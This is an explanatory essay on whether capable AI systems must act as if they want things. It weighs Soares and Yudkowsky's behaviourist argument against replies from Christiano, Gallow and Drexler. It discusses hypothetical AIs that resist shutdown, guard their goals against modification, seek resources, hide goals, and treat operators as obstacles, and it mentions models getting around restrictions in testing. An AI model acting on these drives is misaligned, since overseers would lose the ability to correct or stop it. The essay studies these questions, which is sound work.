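# Must capable AI act as if it wants things? Goal-directed behaviour and tool-like design

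## What it means to say that a machine wants something

A system is goal-directed to the degree that an outcome it steers toward explains and predicts what it does. Biologists and philosophers have argued over this idea for most of a century, mainly in discussing animals and simple machines. It now matters in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, because AI systems carry out long projects as well as answering questions. Some researchers hold that any AI good enough at hard projects will behave as if it wants things. Others reply that such an AI pursues only what people ask it to, or that people can build useful AI that takes no actions or aims only to follow instructions.

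Suppose a small company asks an AI to move its website to a new server by Friday. The new server rejects the files because they are too large, so the AI compresses them and tries again. When the transfer stalls, the AI splits the files into batches and sends them overnight. On Friday the site is running. Nobody had told the AI to compress the files or send them in batches. Did it want to finish the move?

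Saying that a machine wants something usually raises the question of whether it has an inner life, which nobody can yet answer with much confidence. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023), Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, offered a definition that avoids this question. He wrote that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He illustrated this with a blender, adapting a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder. Nobody says that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people would start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. They could do so without knowing anything about how it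 worked inside.

The definition concerns only behaviour. It makes no claim about feeling or consciousness, and it does not require any particular mechanism, such as a stored description of the goal. Soares and Yudkowsky use the word in the same way in *Learning to Want*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI that wants something may or may not have human-style desires. Wanting in this sense also comes in degrees. A chess program that wins however its opponent moves is steering the board toward checkmate, but it does nothing to stop the opponent from unplugging it.

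### From rocks to planners

Soares and Yudkowsky explain the degrees with a series of examples in *The Road to Wanting*, another part of the supplement. They begin with a rock rolling down a hill. A physicist might say loosely that the rock wants to be lower, but it stops in the first ravine it meets. It would make more sense to say this of an object that kept changing course to avoid ravines and so reached the bottom of the mountain.

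Unlike the rock, a thermostat uses feedback, meaning that its action depends on the gap between the present state of the house and a target. In a simple model, a strip made of two metals bends as the temperature changes, switching on a heater at 70°F or an air conditioner at 74°F. This keeps the house within that range through cold nights and warm afternoons. But the thermostat can't detect when its own action has failed. If the thermometer sticks at 67°F, the heater keeps running, because nothing in the device predicts that the reading should have risen by now.

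For the next step, learning, Soares and Yudkowsky turn to the Sphex, a digger wasp. She drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, and comes out to fetch it. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection. The wasp dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. Fabre repeated this forty times on one wasp with the same result, and writers on the mind have long used the story to show that behaviour that looks purposeful can be blind routine.

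The evidence is more mixed than the story suggests. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) recounts that Fabre himself found a second colony of the same species in which the wasps took the cricket straight in after two or three trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham got similar results with another species. Jane Brockmann, who published the most careful test in 1985, moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as fifteen positions each. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection every time, ten stopped repeating it, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. The earlier exceptions dropped out of the popular version in 1963, when the engineer Dean Wooldridge retold the story from a book that had included the Peckhams' result.

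The wasps illustrate the risks of judging machines by their behaviour. Testing one individual with one obstacle is a poor way to measure how flexible a system is, and repetition does not prove mindlessness. Brockmann thought the repeated visits were probably an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck in the burrow, so a wasp that looked trapped in a routine may have been guarding against a problem the experimenter had not considered.

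Soares and Yudkowsky use the beaver to introduce prediction. They admit that they are speculating, but suggest that a beaver's brain can hold a broad aim, such as stopping a leak, and picture what more twigs in a certain place would do. If the first twigs turn out to be rotten, the beaver can expect similar-looking twigs to break too, and find others.

The last step in the series is a planner with a model of the world. Soares and Yudkowsky compare a driver who has memorised a list of turns with one who has learned the street map. If a road is closed, the first driver is stuck, but the second can search through possible routes, predict where each one leads, and pick one that ends in the right place. In their account, evolution repeatedly favoured small steps in this direction because each step let animals cope with a wider range of obstacles, and behaviour looked more like wanting as these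 mechanisms accumulated.

A map also lets a system pursue different destinations, which matters for AI. A thermostat's target is built into the shape of a metal strip, whereas a driver who knows the streets can go to any address a passenger names. Better planning makes a system more persistent in reaching its current destination, but does not by itself tie it to that destination rather than another.

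### Older versions of the idea

People were defining purpose by behaviour long before the debate about AI. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed studying animals and machines in the same way, by their outputs and how those outputs relate to their inputs, leaving internal structure aside. It counted behaviour as purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed to some final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this test. A clock does not, even though its movement is orderly and its designer had a purpose, because its hands are not moving toward any final condition.

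Their explanation was negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. This let them defend teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes, against the objection that it makes the future cause the past, since a torpedo responds to signals that reach it now. They also distinguished feedback that involves prediction, as when a cat runs toward where the mouse will be, from feedback that does not, as when an amoeba follows the source it is reacting to.

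Feedback from the goal is too narrow a criterion. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that people have searched for the Holy Grail, which sends no signals. Soares's definition has a related weakness. It counts only outcomes that a system actually brings about, so an AI that tried everything to reach a result beyond its powers would not qualify. An observer could therefore miss a goal in a weak system and see it only once the system grew stronger. The connection Soares draws between competence and wanting thus comes partly from the definition itself.

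Philosophers of biology have usually worked instead with two properties taken from Ernest Nagel and Gerd Sommerhoff. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, define persistence as the tendency to return to a path toward a goal after a disturbance, and plasticity as the tendency to find such a path from different starting points. A torpedo that veers toward a passing pod of whales and then turns back to the ship is persistent. A student who can reach the lecture hall from either the dining hall or the dormitory shows plasticity. Persistence is close to the part of Soares's definition about obstacles, and plasticity to the part about starting points.

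The standard difficulty for this account is a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom wherever it is pushed, yet few people would call it goal-directed. Nagel excluded the ball because it lacks the internal parts that, in a torpedo, respond to one another to correct an error. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, looked outside the system instead. He argued that goal-directed systems share an arrangement in which something moves within a larger structure, as a bacterium moves within a gradient of food. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) restates this theory and adds that goal-directedness in this sense "requires no intentionality".

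Anyone who wants to judge by behaviour alone can treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. The ball has little of it, since a ridge halfway down the bowl would stop it and it would never go round. Lee and McShea, who also favour degrees, devised numerical measures of persistence and plasticity and applied them to bacteria and to a person following heat. They concluded that the two properties are partly independent, so a system could score well on one and poorly on the other.

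An observer can still read a goal into a machine that lacks one. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay on this mistake, describes a robot whose program tells it to find anything that appears blue and shoot it with a laser. The robot is only running this program, and an observer who describes it as trying to minimise blue soon has to add exceptions, for holograms among other things. The essay compares this to overfitting a curve, which means bending a rule to fit every known case until it can't predict new ones.

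The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to tell when it is useful to describe a system as having goals. A person can predict a system's behaviour from its physics, or from its design, which is how most people predict what an alarm clock will do. A person can also take what Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, called the intentional stance: treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett acknowledged that the stance can be applied to anything, even a lectern, which can be treated as a rational agent that desires to stay where it is, but argued that it adds nothing in that case because everyone already knew what the lectern would do. The stance adds a great deal with a chess computer, because it narrows dozens of legal moves to the few reasonable ones.

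Dennett thinks we are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. In his example, Martians can predict the motion of every particle in a stockbroker's office, including the finger movements that place an order for 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something if they did not see that many different movements, by many different people, would have placed the same order. Similarly, in the website case, compressing files, splitting them and waiting for night have little in common except that each helps to get the site running. An observer who attributes that goal to the AI can also predict what it will do in new situations, for example that it will do something about a server that crashes on Thursday.

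Dennett was willing, half in jest, to extend the stance to thermostats. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* is stricter and requires that the goal unify a set of behaviours that nothing else unifies. An animal's food-seeking meets this condition, because it takes many forms, responds to many different sensations, and has no single physiological explanation that covers just those behaviours. A thermostat probably does not meet it, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

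### Whose goal, and in which system

One AI might move the website because the company asked, while another would have pursued the same result whatever anyone asked. Both get round obstacles, and both want the outcome in Soares's sense. The difference appears only when the instruction changes. The first AI has an assigned goal, which it pursues because an instruction set it and drops when the instruction changes. The second has a goal of its own, which continues to shape what it does whatever people ask.

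The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pressed this distinction in the discussion that followed Soares's essay. If a system is good at identifying which action would produce the most of some quantity X, and does equally well when asked about Y, it may only have a general skill at working out what leads to what. Christiano said that arguments about AI risk require a system to have more than this skill, because people can redirect a system that has only this skill by giving it a different prompt.

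A system's "goal of its own" may have come from training, perhaps on purpose, since a developer might well hope that an AI stays honest through every change of task. But not everything a system pursues across tasks is a goal of its own. People with very different ambitions chase money, and an AI might likewise seek extra computing time on every job simply because it makes every job go faster. The extra time would then be an instrumental goal, which a system pursues because it helps with a further goal. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake. Dennett's account suggests how to tell the two apart in people: asking "why?" leads from means to ends until it reaches something like comfort or survival, where the question normally stops. For an AI, a more practical check is to find a task on which extra computing time doesn't help and see whether the AI still tries to get it.

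A designer's goals are separate from the machine's. The IBM engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue wanted scientific fame and promotion, as Soares and Yudkowsky observe. Deep Blue searched through chess moves, and it did not want its makers to become famous.

In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton write that people mostly set the end goals of current AI agents, and that the agents' freedom lies in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans. For example, a passenger names the destination and the driverless car works out how to get there. Chai and Railton treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, including planning, learning from feedback and acting without outside control, each of which a system can have to a different degree. They note that programs that only classify images do not usually count as agents, because they take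 no action beyond predicting and categorising.

Tool AI supplies answers, predictions or plans and leaves action to people, while an agent chooses and carries out actions over many steps to complete a task. The division is rough, and the same software can fall on either side. Suppose a manager asks a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, how to move the company's website to another server by Friday. Used as a tool, the model produces a plan and stops. If the server then rejects the files, the model does nothing more until the manager types again.

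Now suppose an engineer places the same model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives a model memory and tools and calls it repeatedly. The scaffold sends the model the company's instruction and a record of everything done so far. The model replies with a command, and the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. When the server rejects the files, the scaffold adds the error message to the record, and the model replies with a command to compress them. The model hasn't changed, but the whole system now gets around obstacles on the way to a fixed outcome. By Soares's definition, the system wants the site moved. The goal is a line of text, and if the engineer replaces it, the system will steer toward a different outcome.

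People discussing Soares's essay disagreed about what follows from this. One argued that wanting is a spectrum and that prompts and scaffolds move a language model along it. Another replied that human engineering steered the agents of the time and that people understood this engineering reasonably well, but allowed that a model inside such a system could have hidden goals. A finding about the whole system therefore does not settle what the model inside it would do under other instructions.

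The boundary of the system can also include a person. If the manager carries out every suggestion without reading it and pastes back every error message, the manager and the model together behave much as the scaffolded system did. Whether the model is still only a tool then depends on how much the manager decides.

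## The case that hard tasks make AI act as if it wants things

By 2023 some people were citing language models as evidence against the older worry about AI agents, since the models wrote fluently and did not seem to pursue goals. Soares replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. The models of the time were also bad at long-horizon tasks, which take many dependent steps and require changes of plan when surprises occur. His examples were large engineering projects and a long series of novels with foreshadowing. He claimed that the models' lack of wanting and their lack of skill at these tasks were "more-or-less the same fact", so an AI that became good at them would also start to behave as if it wanted things.

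Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who later reviewed the essay, thought this was its main insight. Investors complain that AI can't yet found and run a company by itself. That same limitation reassures people who worry about AI, so overcoming it would also remove their reassurance.

### The argument from obstacles

Soares and Yudkowsky's argument has four steps:

1. Hard tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
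2. Nobody can therefore write out a complete plan in advance.
3. An AI will succeed reliably only if it keeps revising its plan and aiming again at the same target.
4. To keep steering toward one target despite obstacles is to want it, in the behaviourist sense.

In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they consider whether an AI could cure Alzheimer's disease without persisting through setbacks, working out what it needs to know and designing its own experiments. Their answer is "possibly", because an AI with good intuitions might find a simple drug that works. They think cancer is more likely to require a deep understanding of human biology, and that ageing would require an AI that is "dogged" and strategic. So the argument applies to some valuable tasks much more than to others, and nobody knows exactly which tasks it covers.

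The claim about planning comes from an earlier comment by Soares, quoted in the discussion of his essay. He argued that the full plan for something like a programme of biological experiments would be too big to write. Suppose each experiment has three possible results and the right next experiment depends on everything found so far. A complete plan for twenty experiments would have to cover about 3.5 billion sequences of results (3 to the power of 20), although the scientists would see only one of them. Some results would also call for new concepts, which the planner would have to invent even for results that never happen. Keeping the planner running and having it work through each result as it arrives takes far less computation.

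The planner then has to keep pursuing the same target. Soares points out that a system that switched to a new target at every obstacle would not reliably reach its original one. A system could also give up, and some researchers would like to build AI that gives up easily, but giving up doesn't get the task done.

A scientist could help with the re-aiming by reading each result and asking the AI what to try next. The scientist, rather than the AI, would then be keeping to the target. Soares and Yudkowsky expect people to hand over more and more of this work. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, also from the supplement, they point out that AI companies are deliberately building agents because customers and investors want them, and that longer tasks require more initiative from the AI. Their prediction is about business, and a company or a government could decide otherwise.

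The last step is a definition, and Soares himself said that the connection felt "almost tautological". That makes the argument hard to refute but limits what it proves. It rules out an AI that people might hope for, one that carries a research programme through ten years of setbacks without ever behaving as though it wanted anything. It doesn't establish what the AI will pursue, for how long, or whether its operators can give it a different goal.

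### Why training would favour wanting

Developers can train an AI by letting it attempt tasks and adjusting the numbers inside it so that whatever led to success becomes more likely. Soares and Yudkowsky think this process will produce an AI that wants things, without anyone programming it to, for the same reason that evolution produced animals that want things. The two drivers from the previous section, one who memorises turns and one who learns the street map, illustrate that reason.

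Suppose a town has 100 addresses and training rewards a driver for every completed trip. A driver who memorises turns needs a separate list for each pair of starting point and destination, or 9,900 lists. With a map, the driver needs only a way to search it for routes and a way to check that a route ends in the right place, and can also make trips that never came up in training. The more varied the trips, the more training favours anything in the system that works like a map and a search. *The Road to Wanting* describes the result as a model of the world joined to a search for plans, with "an outcome evaluator" inside it.

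Goal-directed behaviour can develop gradually. Soares and Yudkowsky note that mice would have kept spider-sized brains, which use less energy, if flexible thinking had no benefit below the human level. Similarly, training could strengthen an AI's planning little by little without any developer deciding to create an agent.

The example of the drivers supports the case for skill better than the case for lasting goals. The driver with the map earns a reward for reaching whatever address the passenger gives, so a driver who preferred the railway station would lose rewards on every trip to somewhere else. But the trips may have something in common, such as the need for fuel or a passenger rating at the end, and training could produce a driver who pursues that on every trip. Whether it would depends on what the training rewards and what the system learns from it, and the example doesn't show either.

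### Three claims about wanting

People who discuss this argument often run together three claims that need different support.

Any AI acting on instructions wants something in a thin sense, as the scaffolded system did when it moved the company's website. This is true by definition, and it isn't alarming, because a new instruction changes what the system wants. Christiano objected that arguments about AI risk shift from this sense of "want" to a stronger one.

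Another claim is that AIs will act more as if they want things as they get better at long tasks. Soares predicts that the more an AI's performance depends on making and revising long-term plans, the more consistently it will steer toward specific outcomes. He and Yudkowsky see early signs of this in incidents where models got around restrictions during testing. The prediction is about how firmly an AI holds to a target while it works, so an AI might pursue one through a month of setbacks and still drop it when the company cancels the job.

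The boldest claim is that an AI need not end up with the target people asked for or trained it to pursue. Soares presented this separately and admitted giving it "even less argument". He wrote that an AI that learns to achieve X in training has to want something, but not necessarily X. He thought it "very unlikely" that an AI's real target would be exactly what its programmers intended, and expected a mix of things that had correlated with X during training. A reader could accept that wanting grows with competence and still reject this claim. Most of the danger he describes depends on it, because an AI that is good at removing obstacles is much more worrying if nobody chose its goal.

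### Evolution and birth control

Soares and Yudkowsky support the claim about mismatched targets mainly with the example of human evolution. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes a creature passes on, through its own offspring and by helping relatives. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them, and people who got these things tended to leave more descendants. Soares suggests that aliens watching them might have concluded that humans were trying to maximise their fitness. When humans later invented birth control, it became clear that they had wanted other things.

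Yudkowsky had made the point years earlier in *Thou Art Godshatter*, by imagining creatures who cared only about fitness. Unlike humans, they would have sex only to reproduce, and they would eat because they had reasoned that food was necessary, so they would give up sweets as soon as sweets harmed their chances. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* adds that a want can be useful without matching the task exactly. Hunger served fitness well while humans had few ways to satisfy their wants at fitness's expense, and the mismatch showed only once they were clever enough to create new ones. If AI followed the same pattern, its target could differ from the intended one without anyone noticing during training and early use.

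This is a clear case of a process that selected for results producing creatures who wanted something else, so we can't assume that an AI trained for X will want X. But one case can't show how often this happens, so it isn't enough to support "very unlikely".

Evolution and AI training also differ in important ways. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* argues that fitness was never a fixed target. It measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time, and the favoured traits keep changing. Developers who train an AI to classify pictures reward the same thing throughout, so the AI should be much more likely, on the essay's account, to do what they selected it for. In the discussion afterwards, a reader replied that training would still settle on the simplest way to match human values on the training data. The essay's author accepted a weaker form of the evolution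 argument along these lines.

Early humans also received no instruction to spread their genes, and they could not have understood one. A language model, by contrast, can read a written request and often work out what the writer meant. The analogy with natural selection therefore bears on whether an AI will want what its developers trained it for, but it is a poor guide to whether an AI will pursue what people ask.

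*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals, but allows that someone could rebuild the argument by comparing evolution to a loss function, the score that training is meant to reduce. Its more serious objection is that the analogy is out of date, because researchers can now train an AI by whatever method interests them and observe how it handles inputs unlike its training data. Even poor evidence of this kind, it argues, is better than an analogy with our ancestors. This seems right. The history of birth control was a good reason to check whether AI pursues something other than its training target, but it isn't a substitute for testing AI directly.

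### From wanting to danger

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even an AI with a goal as strange as computing more digits of pi would have a reason to stop people from switching it off and trying again. Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same instrumental goals useful.

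In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced systems would protect themselves from harm, guard their goals against modification and try to acquire resources. His favourite example is a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on (Omohundro, 2016, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*). *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors. It might also spread copies of itself so that losing one would matter less.

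Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named five goals of this kind: survival, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, but many people do it because it avoids trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

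The argument applies only if the system acts on a final goal. Bostrom's case for self-preservation starts with an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. An AI that cared only about answering the present question would not have this reason to keep running once it had answered.

The case of an assigned goal is less clear. Suppose an AI's goal is to have the company's website running on the new server by Friday, whatever the company decides in the meantime. If the company cancels the move on Wednesday, the cancellation is an obstacle to that goal. But if the AI's goal is to do whatever the company currently asks, the cancellation removes its reason to continue.

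Bostrom attached several qualifications. A software agent that can copy itself may place little value on the survival of any particular copy. An agent might deliberately change its own final goals, for example so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. Intelligence is also not always worth the resources it uses. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

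In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines. The first is that power or money would be useful to an agent that had it, and the second is that a rational agent will pursue it. Only the second claim predicts what an AI will do. Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire. A billion dollars might well help Gallow pursue many ends, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to get it, because the money isn't worth the time it would take and the attempt could easily fail.

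To test the claim about behaviour, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires nobody knows. Gallow represents her desires with a function that gives every way the world could turn out a number, which is higher for outcomes she likes better. Gallow picks this function at random and asks which of *n* options it would be rational for Sia to choose. An option counts as convergent in a weak sense if she has a better than 1 in *n* chance of choosing it.

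Using this method, Gallow finds that Sia tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and give her more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources. For example, if Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as quickly as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay her. Gallow concludes that the three biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

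Nobody will pick an AI's desires at random, though. Gallow mentions the objection that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it might want. But the tasks that Soares and Yudkowsky have in mind are ones for which resources are worth the trouble of getting. Curing ageing, unlike fetching milk, would take laboratories, money and years of work. Gallow's result is a good reply to anyone who says that almost any goal leads to a search for power, but it applies much less to ambitious goals that take a long time to achieve.

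Other philosophers have questioned parts of the thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has the goal it would be failing to serve. Gallow's finding about desires is different, but agents could tend to keep their desires even if rationality does not require it. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin, 2024) argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that philosophers' existing accounts do not support the dangerous version.

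People hold some goals more persistently than others, which makes them a mixed precedent for AI. A participant in the discussion of Soares's essay compared many human wants to a business that makes apple pies when they are profitable and closes without resistance when they are not. Another replied that the pies were only a means, and that the owner's wish for money or status would be much more persistent. This reply fits Bostrom's argument that agents will protect their goals, which covers only final goals. He expects agents to change their subgoals all the time.

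Even an agent that seeks power may not seek much of it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point to nation-states, which often pursue power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they also care a little about people elsewhere. How far an AI would go in seeking power depends on what else it wants and how strongly.

### The chess program and the overturned board

Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off, but real chess programs do not. One critic of Soares's essay pointed out that a chess program plans brilliantly within the game but does not react if someone flips over the board, swaps the pieces mid-game or refuses to make its moves. If the program counts as wanting to win under Soares's definition, the critic argued, then knowing that an AI wants something does not help us predict how it will behave in the real world. If it does not count, then an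 AI can plan far ahead without wanting anything.

Soares had already described the difference between chess and longer tasks as one of degree, writing that whether an AI acts as though it wants things "isn't an all-or-nothing question". On this view, the chess program wants checkmate only to a limited extent, because it can overcome any obstacle an opponent creates with legal moves but none from outside the game.

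The chess program's model of the world contains only pieces, squares and rules. Without a plug or a person who might pull it in that model, the program will never find a plan for protecting the plug, however deeply it searches. Omohundro's argument works only if the robot's model includes the possibility that someone switches it off and the effect this would have on how much chess gets played.

Treating wanting as a matter of degree answers the dilemma but weakens Soares's argument. Chess programs became far better than any human without coming to want anything beyond the board, so planning skill does not by itself make a system want a wider range of things. The prediction has to rest on how many kinds of obstacle a task presents. Soares's own examples fit this reading, because an engineering project can go wrong in more ways than a chess game can. But he can no longer infer directly from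 an AI's wanting something that it will act in a particular way, such as resisting shutdown. At the end of the essay he warned that when people try to shut down an AI of this kind, they will be "just another wrench" in its plans. Whether the AI would treat them that way depends on what it knows about shutdown and how it evaluates it.

Ignorance is a weak safeguard for capable agents. An AI that runs a company's servers has to know about power cuts and crashed programs to do its job, so it will also know what happens when someone turns it off. Soares and Yudkowsky think AI companies are trying to move beyond the narrowness of chess programs. In *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* they write that the best way to predict a chess program's next move is to ask which move is most likely to win, and that AI researchers hope to build systems that try to win in the same way at complex real-world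 tasks.

Such an agent could still know exactly what an off switch does and treat an order to stop as the end of its task. Byrnes suggests that an AI, like a person, could want both to complete a long project and to act with integrity, and that the second desire could prevail when the two conflict. Such an AI might solve every technical problem it met and still stop when its operators told it to. Soares's scale would miss this, because it measures how many obstacles an AI can overcome and not whether the AI treats its operators as obstacles.

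## The case that an AI's goals are whatever it is asked to pursue

Christiano replied to Soares that a system good at finding ways to increase X may do equally well when asked about Y, since it needs nearly all the same knowledge. A system advising a theatre manager might recommend cheap tickets if she asks how to fill the most seats, and more expensive ones if she asks how to make the most money. Being good at filling seats doesn't commit the system to that goal, so she can change what it pursues by asking a different question.

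Soares had argued that a long project needs more than one answer, because nobody can write out the full plan in advance. His critics didn't see this as a problem, because the manager can report what has happened and ask again as often as needed, and a scaffold can do the asking for her. Christiano pointed out that language models in such loops were already changing course around obstacles in 2023. He thought that people who said the models didn't seem to want things meant instead that the models showed no preferences about their own training, and none that stayed the same over time.

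### Two meanings of "want"

Christiano's charge is that the argument for danger combines two statements that use "want" differently:

- If people use an AI to achieve a long-horizon task, the system as a whole wanted to achieve it.
- If an AI wants something, it will undermine its overseers' tests and safety measures.

The statement about long tasks applies even to an agent that drops its task as soon as someone cancels it, but the statement about safety measures is believable only for an agent that would hold on to its goal. Christiano called moving between the two statements "a sleight of hand". In his view, the case for AI risk depends on people being unable to control what an AI wants, or to test it, and the definition doesn't establish either.

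Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-founded the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting nonprofit, replied that a want people can change with a prompt is still a want. He agreed that an AI that wanted only what its prompt specified would be "super safe". But he said Soares's title was about wanting, not "hidden uncontrollable wanting". He preferred to establish first that skill at long tasks goes with wanting, and then to debate whether people could see and control what future systems want.

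One critic answered that it would be clearer to show people language models achieving goals, and to say that these agents would become frightening if they wanted something that conflicted with what humans want. Kokotajlo said he already explained the problem in almost exactly this way. He is right about the word "want", since Soares had defined it openly. But if control is a separate question, an AI's skill at long tasks does not by itself show that it will resist its operators.

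Another exchange exposed a limit in Christiano's example. A participant said he could plan how to destroy the world, in answer to a question, without wanting to destroy it. The reply was that this shows someone can plan X without wanting X, which Soares accepts, but not that someone can plan X without wanting anything. People answer hard questions for reasons of their own, perhaps to win an argument, and an AI that was good at hard questions might also answer them in order to achieve some further goal. Asking it about Y instead of X wouldn't reveal that goal, because it would have the same reason to answer both questions well.

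Christiano thought an AI system that earned high reward across many different situations would be particularly likely to want reward, or something that had consistently accompanied reward in training. He expected this tendency to grow as models became more generally competent, so each new language model would provide some evidence about it. He disagreed with Soares that wanting was specially linked to long tasks.

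### What made the agents of 2023 easy to redirect

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued that a new prompt could redirect the agents of the time. His reasons were that people had written the prompts and scaffolds that kept an agent on its task, and that they could read its intermediate goals in the reasoning it wrote out as it worked. He compared such an agent to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long term and keeps giving the employee new instructions.

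Greenblatt added that an agent's goals might no longer be easy to see or change if most of its ability came from a lot of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) rather than from imitating people or from human engineering. Another participant thought this was likely to happen, because anyone willing to train an agent this way would gain power over those who weren't.

Another suggestion was to reward short-sighted behaviour directly. Suppose an AI has to complete a project over six months. A person reviews each hour of its work and rates how good the actions look for the long-term objective, and the AI is rewarded for those ratings rather than for the final result. The participant who proposed this thought the AI would be far more likely to want to take actions the reviewer would approve of than to want the result six months away. He admitted that it might perform worse, and nobody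 knew by how much. An AI trained this way would still have a goal, but one much closer to its reviewer's judgment.

### Drexler's argument from selection

Christiano's example shows that a capable system could lack goals of its own. Eric Drexler, an Oxford researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, gave a reason to expect AI systems to be like this in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025). He argues that our ideas about intelligence come from animals, and that evolution selects for different things than AI developers do.

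Evolution selects whole organisms, so an animal that dies before it breeds passes on nothing, however clever it was. Every living thing descends from an unbroken line of ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce. Drexler concludes that every mental capacity in animals exists because it supported behaviour that helped them survive and reproduce.

Developers adjust a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce its errors on training tasks, and they choose designs, datasets and training procedures by how useful the results are. Training gradually changes a poor set of parameters into a better one, which keeps much of what the model had already learned. Developers can also apply a good idea to unrelated systems as soon as someone publishes it, whereas bats can't inherit the wings of birds. Nothing in this development process rewards an individual system for continuing to exist.

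This is a good reason not to expect a survival instinct. But it doesn't answer Omohundro and Bostrom, because the agents in their argument protect themselves only as a means to their goals. Drexler replies that many people who repeat Bostrom's thesis forget that it applies only to systems that act on final goals. A system can represent a goal and reason about it without acting on it, much as a novelist can work out what a murderer would do next.

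Drexler therefore has to argue that AI systems won't have lasting final goals. His argument rests on "responsive agency", his term for applying intelligence to a task when someone supplies a prompt or a role. Training rewards good performance on the task at hand, and he sees no reason for it to produce a goal that continues between tasks. Omohundro's chess robot wants to go on playing, but Drexler argues that training a system to win at a game doesn't train it to want to play often, "or at all".

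Drexler then questions whether there is a single system that could have the goal. Many AI products combine models with different specialities. They may call up dozens of models for a brief job and shut them down afterwards, so no single entity lasts from start to finish. Knowledge can still last through what Drexler calls fleet learning, in which many copies of a system contribute their experience to a shared update. Each copy benefits from what the others encountered, and none has to care about its own future for this to work.

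Finally, Drexler describes how people could use such systems on very large projects. His "structured agency architecture" separates planning, choice, action and feedback. Suppose a city wants to replace its water mains. Some models draft alternative plans, and others look for flaws and estimate costs. The council chooses a plan or sends them all back. Separate agents order pipe and schedule crews within fixed budgets, while another system reports the results so the council can change the plan. Drexler would limit each agent's authority and resources but not its intelligence.

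Drexler says the arrangement reduces risk without eliminating it. People could use it to carry out a project lasting decades without giving the whole goal to one AI. Whether companies will organise AI this way depends on what customers pay for.

### AI as a set of services

Drexler developed these ideas before modern language models existed. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk in London, Drexler (2018) observed that early writers on advanced AI had people as their only example of intelligence, and simplified that example into a rational agent with a goal. By 2018 researchers could look at real AI systems instead. Drexler saw them as products of research and development that performed tasks, which he called services, in a limited time with limited resources.

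Drexler's technical report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described what it called Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of AI services that would eventually cover every task people want done, including developing new services. AI could then speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself to become more powerful. Agents would be among the products of this process, but the process wouldn't need an agent to direct it.

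Drexler's main example of great intelligence without agency is translation. A translator does better work if it understands history, human motives and, for a chemistry textbook, chemistry. A perfect one might need to know almost everything. It would still take in text in one language and return text in another, and Drexler thinks it would be wrong to call it an agent.

Many services do require agents. A driverless car has to plan and act, and so does a system that carries out military tactics. Drexler claims that such agents can have limited tasks, while systems that plan at a higher level offer options to people. A commander might ask for several plans that strike different balances between damage to the enemy, civilian deaths and international opinion. Drexler expects the commander to insist on choosing, because people in charge don't want to give up power to a machine that guesses what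 they want.

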